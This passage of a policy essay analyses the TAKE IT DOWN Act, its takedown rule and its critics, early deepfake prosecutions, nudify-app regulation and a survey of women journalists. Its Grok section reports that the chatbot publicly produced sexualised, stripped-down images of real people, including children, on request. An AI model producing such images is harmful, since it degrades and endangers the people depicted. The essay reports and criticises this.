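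The Syrian example still applies, though, because footage of guards abusing a stripped prisoner is both a nude image of someone who did not consent and evidence of a crime. An automated filter could easily delete it, so even a narrow law needs an exception for evidence and reporting.

The right of appeal conflicts with the victim's need for speed. If a faked nude stays up during an appeal, the victim suffers until the appeal is decided. If the platform removes content before hearing appeals, an official can temporarily hide genuine footage by filing a false complaint. For sexual images, removing first is usually better, because a platform can restore a video removed by mistake but cannot recall a picture that thousands of people have saved. The platform would also have to keep a private copy of what it removes, so that evidence like the Syrian videos survives until the appeal. Gregory did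 not address either point in the interview.

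## New laws, platform conduct and evidence since 2025

Congress passed a federal law on sexual deepfakes less than eighteen months after Gregory asked the House for one. The House approved the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) by 409 votes to 2, the Senate passed it unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Gregory does not seem to have published an assessment of the Act, or of the later scandal over the chatbot Grok, so any comparison has to start from his proposals between 2019 and 2024.

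### What the Take It Down Act punishes

The Act creates a crime, which took effect immediately, and a separate duty on platforms. Anyone who knowingly publishes a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without their consent faces up to two years in prison if the publication was meant to cause, or did cause, psychological, financial or reputational harm. Congress made exceptions for matters of public concern and for anything the person had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

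Because actual harm is enough, a man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke can't escape by saying he bore her no grudge, which was the weakness Representative Timmons had seen in revenge porn laws. When the victim is under 18, the maximum sentence is three years and prosecutors need not prove harm, but they must show an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Boys like those in the New Jersey case could therefore argue that they lacked this intent. That would usually be a poor argument, and the most explicit images of children fall under older and harsher laws.

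A digital forgery can be made with AI, other software or "any other computer-generated or technological means". Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone used AI, so it would not matter how the Ayyub video was made, which is still unknown. They also don't have to find the maker, because a person who knowingly reposts a forgery also publishes it, and Ayyub had given the police a list of accounts.

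However, the definition covers only images that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, would find indistinguishable from authentic ones. Gregory had pointed out that these images need not look real to do harm. A crude face-swap can humiliate a woman even when it is obviously fake, but publishing it is not a crime under the Act. The test does protect cartoons and obvious satire, which Gregory also wanted. A photorealistic picture of a naked politician would need the exception for public concern.

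Making a forgery without publishing it is not an offence either. Threatening to publish one is an offence if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress, with a maximum sentence of 18 months where the target is an adult. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. That covers a man who makes a fake and only shows it to friends on his phone. The offence is hard to enforce because the police seldom hear of an image that nobody has posted or sent.

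American victims got no new right to sue. A 2022 federal statute lets people sue over real intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it also covers faked ones, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (August 2025).

### The 48-hour rule and its critics

The duty on platforms began a year later, on 19 May 2026. A website or app that mainly hosts users' material must give people a way to report intimate images, real or fake, published without their consent. It must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that she did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer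 protection agency, enforces the duty.

Gregory had objected that victims had to find and report every copy, and the Act removes about half of that burden. One request should remove all identical copies from a platform, presumably through fingerprinting, but a victim must still contact each platform separately, and a cropped or recoloured copy may not count as identical. Congress did not expressly require platforms to block the same image from being uploaded again, as Ayyub had feared would happen.

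Search engines also seem to fall outside the duty, because they don't mainly provide a forum for users' material. Gregory had wanted search engines to drop sites for sexual deepfakes from their results. Congress explicitly excluded email and left it unclear whether a private messaging service like WhatsApp is covered.

The Associated Press reported in April 2025 that the bill's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, took it up after meeting a girl and her mother who had spent nearly a year trying to get Snapchat to remove a deepfake made of the girl when she was 14. A two-day deadline is much better than a year's wait, though two days is still long enough for a video to spread as far as Ayyub's did.

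The critics object that the Take It Down Act omits two safeguards found in American copyright law, which lets people contest the removal of their uploads by sending a counter-notice and penalizes frivolous claims. Even with these safeguards, copyright claims often inundate platforms, which tend to remove material without checking whether a claim is valid, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

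When the bill passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that it lacked protection against bad-faith requests and that platforms would rely on crude automated filters. The EFF also said that Trump had spoken of using the law against his critics. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's objection is more telling, because that group exists to fight non-consensual sexual images. Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos* reported that the group called the removal rule "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be counterproductive for victims.

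A rough calculation shows why platforms would remove too much. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a moderator thinks a complaint has a one in a hundred chance of being valid, leaving the post up carries an expected penalty of up to $531. Congress shields the platform from liability if it removes the post in good faith, even if the image proves lawful. The real risk of leaving it up is smaller, since the FTC has to bring a case and show that the platform failed to comply reasonably. But the platform's own wish to keep the post is the only incentive against removing it.

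Gregory's Syrian example makes a good test. A video of guards abusing a stripped prisoner would probably not break the criminal part of the Act, which exempts matters of public concern. Congress did not repeat that exemption in the removal rule. An official who posed as the prisoner's representative could get the video taken down in two days, the Act would not punish the lie, and the person who posted the video would have no right under it to contest the removal. (A genuine request from the prisoner is a harder case, because he may want the images gone even though they are evidence of a crime against him.)

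Supporters have said more about the need for speed than about false complaints. The best reply to concerns about false complaints comes from The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), which is itself critical. It suggests that Congress may have left out a counter-notice deliberately, to avoid harming victims a second time. In copyright disputes, a claimant who receives a counter-notice has to sue to keep the material down. Under the same rule, a woman who had just got a fake nude removed would have to go to court, perhaps against an anonymous abuser. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, from the domestic violence network NNEDV, welcomed the Act and described powerful new tools for survivors, but warned of possible difficulties for their privacy and for protected expression.

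This reply justifies removing an image first, but not the lack of an appeal. A platform could keep the image offline while it hears the uploader's side, and a penalty for knowingly false requests would not burden honest victims. Gregory's conditions for such laws are narrow scope, transparency and a right of appeal. The criminal offence largely meets the first, but the removal rule is broader and provides no appeal.

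The Act also does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject. On the day the duty began, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to include these numbers in their regular transparency reports. Without this data, neither critics nor supporters can show how common false complaints are.

### Early enforcement

Prosecutors have used the Act mostly against men who targeted many women. In April 2026, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The U.S. Department of Justice believed this was the first conviction under the Act. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. According to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, he sent AI-generated harassment to at least six women.

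404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that Strahler received 15 years in September. The length of his sentence is weak evidence about the Act, which allows only two years for publishing a forgery of an adult. The hundred AI models on his phone are more relevant to Gregory's proposals. If one company's model began refusing his requests, he would have many others to use, so most of the market would need safeguards to hinder someone like him.

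In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men, who are presumed innocent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that one posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women and the other posted about 113 albums depicting about 50. The women included actresses, singers, political figures and some who were not public figures.

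The following month, American authorities seized two web addresses that people had used to publish hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. Italian police had alerted them to the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* lists journalists, legislators and government officials among the women depicted. This supports Gregory's claim about who the targets are, because his summary of Deeptrace's 2019 count had not mentioned journalists. Prosecutors did not say how many of the women were journalists. Visitors could browse the site by tags, including "degradation", which fits the view that many users wanted to see women humiliated and did not need to believe the images were real.

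Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against a single ex-boyfriend, classmate or colleague. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarised Court Watch's review, noted that every case so far had involved several women. The doubt seems right, because someone who posts hundreds of public albums leaves more evidence, and gives prosecutors more reason to spend months on the case, than a hostile acquaintance who targets one journalist.

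Enforcement against platforms appears to have been limited to warnings. The FTC's chairman wrote to fifteen large companies, including X, before the duty began, and the agency opened a complaints website when it took effect (FTC, 2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain if a platform missed the deadline. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act.

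### Grok

Around the turn of 2026, about seven months after the Act became law, people on X asked the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of others, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise stripped down, and Grok did so publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI builds Grok and also ran X, the social network where the chatbot answers users' posts. Techdirt recounts that Musk joined in, asking for a bikini picture with his own face on it and replying "perfect" to the result. When the press pointed out that some of the people in the images were children, he said that anyone who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences".

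He had promised consequences for users. Police have since arrested several people for making sexual images of children with Grok, in some cases after X reported them, and in July 2026 xAI sued a user. By then, other people were already suing xAI to hold it liable for what its model had made.

Much of what Grok produced probably falls outside the Take It Down Act. *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, by the victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg, lists what an image must show to be covered, such as genitals, a woman's nipples or a sex act. A picture that puts a woman in a bikini shows none of these, although she may find it as degrading as a nude, and the person who asked for it may have intended it to degrade her.

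For more explicit images, the difficulty is the word "knowingly". A user who asks for a fake nude in a public thread plainly intends to publish it, but a company whose software posts the picture automatically can say it knew nothing about that image. X had no duty to remove anything under the Act until 19 May, more than four months after the scandal began. That duty applies only once a victim complains, and Congress did not require anyone to stop Grok from making the picture.

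Gregory's idea of pipeline responsibility would have put duties on the model builder, the app maker and the platform. With Grok, one business filled all three roles. David Doermann's objection that controls came too late is serious for models that run on a laptop, but Grok runs on computers that xAI controls, so the company can refuse a request before Grok makes an image. Usually, a platform can also block images made with another company's tool. That check is much weaker when the same firm builds the tool, posts its output and gains from the attention.

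So there was no duty on the builder, though that was the duty most likely to have helped. Gregory had not specified what a company must refuse, and Minnesota's attempt to do so shows how hard it is. The state passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, a technology writer with no sympathy for Musk or nudify apps, thought the company had a good case because legislators had drafted the ban far too broadly. A narrower rule might require a hosted service to refuse sexualised edits of a real person's photograph unless it has evidence of consent. It would not restrict general image editing, and it would apply whether or not the result looks real.

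The Take It Down Act regulates nudify apps only indirectly. On 20 May 2026 the FTC warned twelve companies offering such tools that they seemed to have no process for victims to request removal. In its template letter, the FTC treats the services as platforms covered by the Act but says it has not formally found a violation. If the complaint is read literally, a company could resolve it by adding a removal form and still sell fake nudes of women who don't know the images exist.

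The European Union appears to have banned nudify apps outright. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported in May that amendments to the EU's AI Act prohibit them, with enforcement expected from December 2026. Such a ban comes closer to Gregory's idea of responsibility early in the pipeline than anything in the American statute, though much depends on whether it also covers a general chatbot like Grok, which can undress people in images but exists for other purposes.

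### A survey of women journalists and activists

Gregory had cases but hardly any figures to support his claim that deepfakes are a weapon against women journalists and activists. In late 2025, UN Women surveyed 641 women journalists, activists and human rights defenders in 119 countries. Six per cent reported deepfakes or manipulated images, and 12 per cent reported that someone had shared personal images of them without consent.

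These figures confirm that the abuse extends well beyond a few famous cases to the group Gregory was most worried about. However, twice as many women reported the sharing of personal images as reported fakes. That is an argument for laws that cover both real and synthetic images, as the Take It Down Act does.

The 6% figure covers "manipulated images", which can include ordinary photo editing, as in the Indonesian activist's case, and need not be sexual. It is therefore not a rate for sexual deepfakes. The low figure also does not contradict Gregory's claim that sexual abuse is the most common malicious use of deepfakes, because the survey measured the share of women who reported a fake, not the share of fakes that are sexual.

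The 6% is also not a reliable estimate of the worldwide rate. No register of women activists exists from which to draw a random sample, and 641 people in 119 countries is only about five per country. Women who have suffered abuse may be more willing to answer such a survey, which would raise the figure. Women who have left journalism or activism because of abuse are harder to reach, which would lower it, and they matter most to Gregory's argument about withdrawal from public life.

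Even among those who answered, too few women reported deepfakes to show whether deepfakes silence women more than other abuse does. If half of 38 women said they had censored themselves, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, even assuming a random sample. Only a very large difference between them and women who had faced threats or insults would be detectable.
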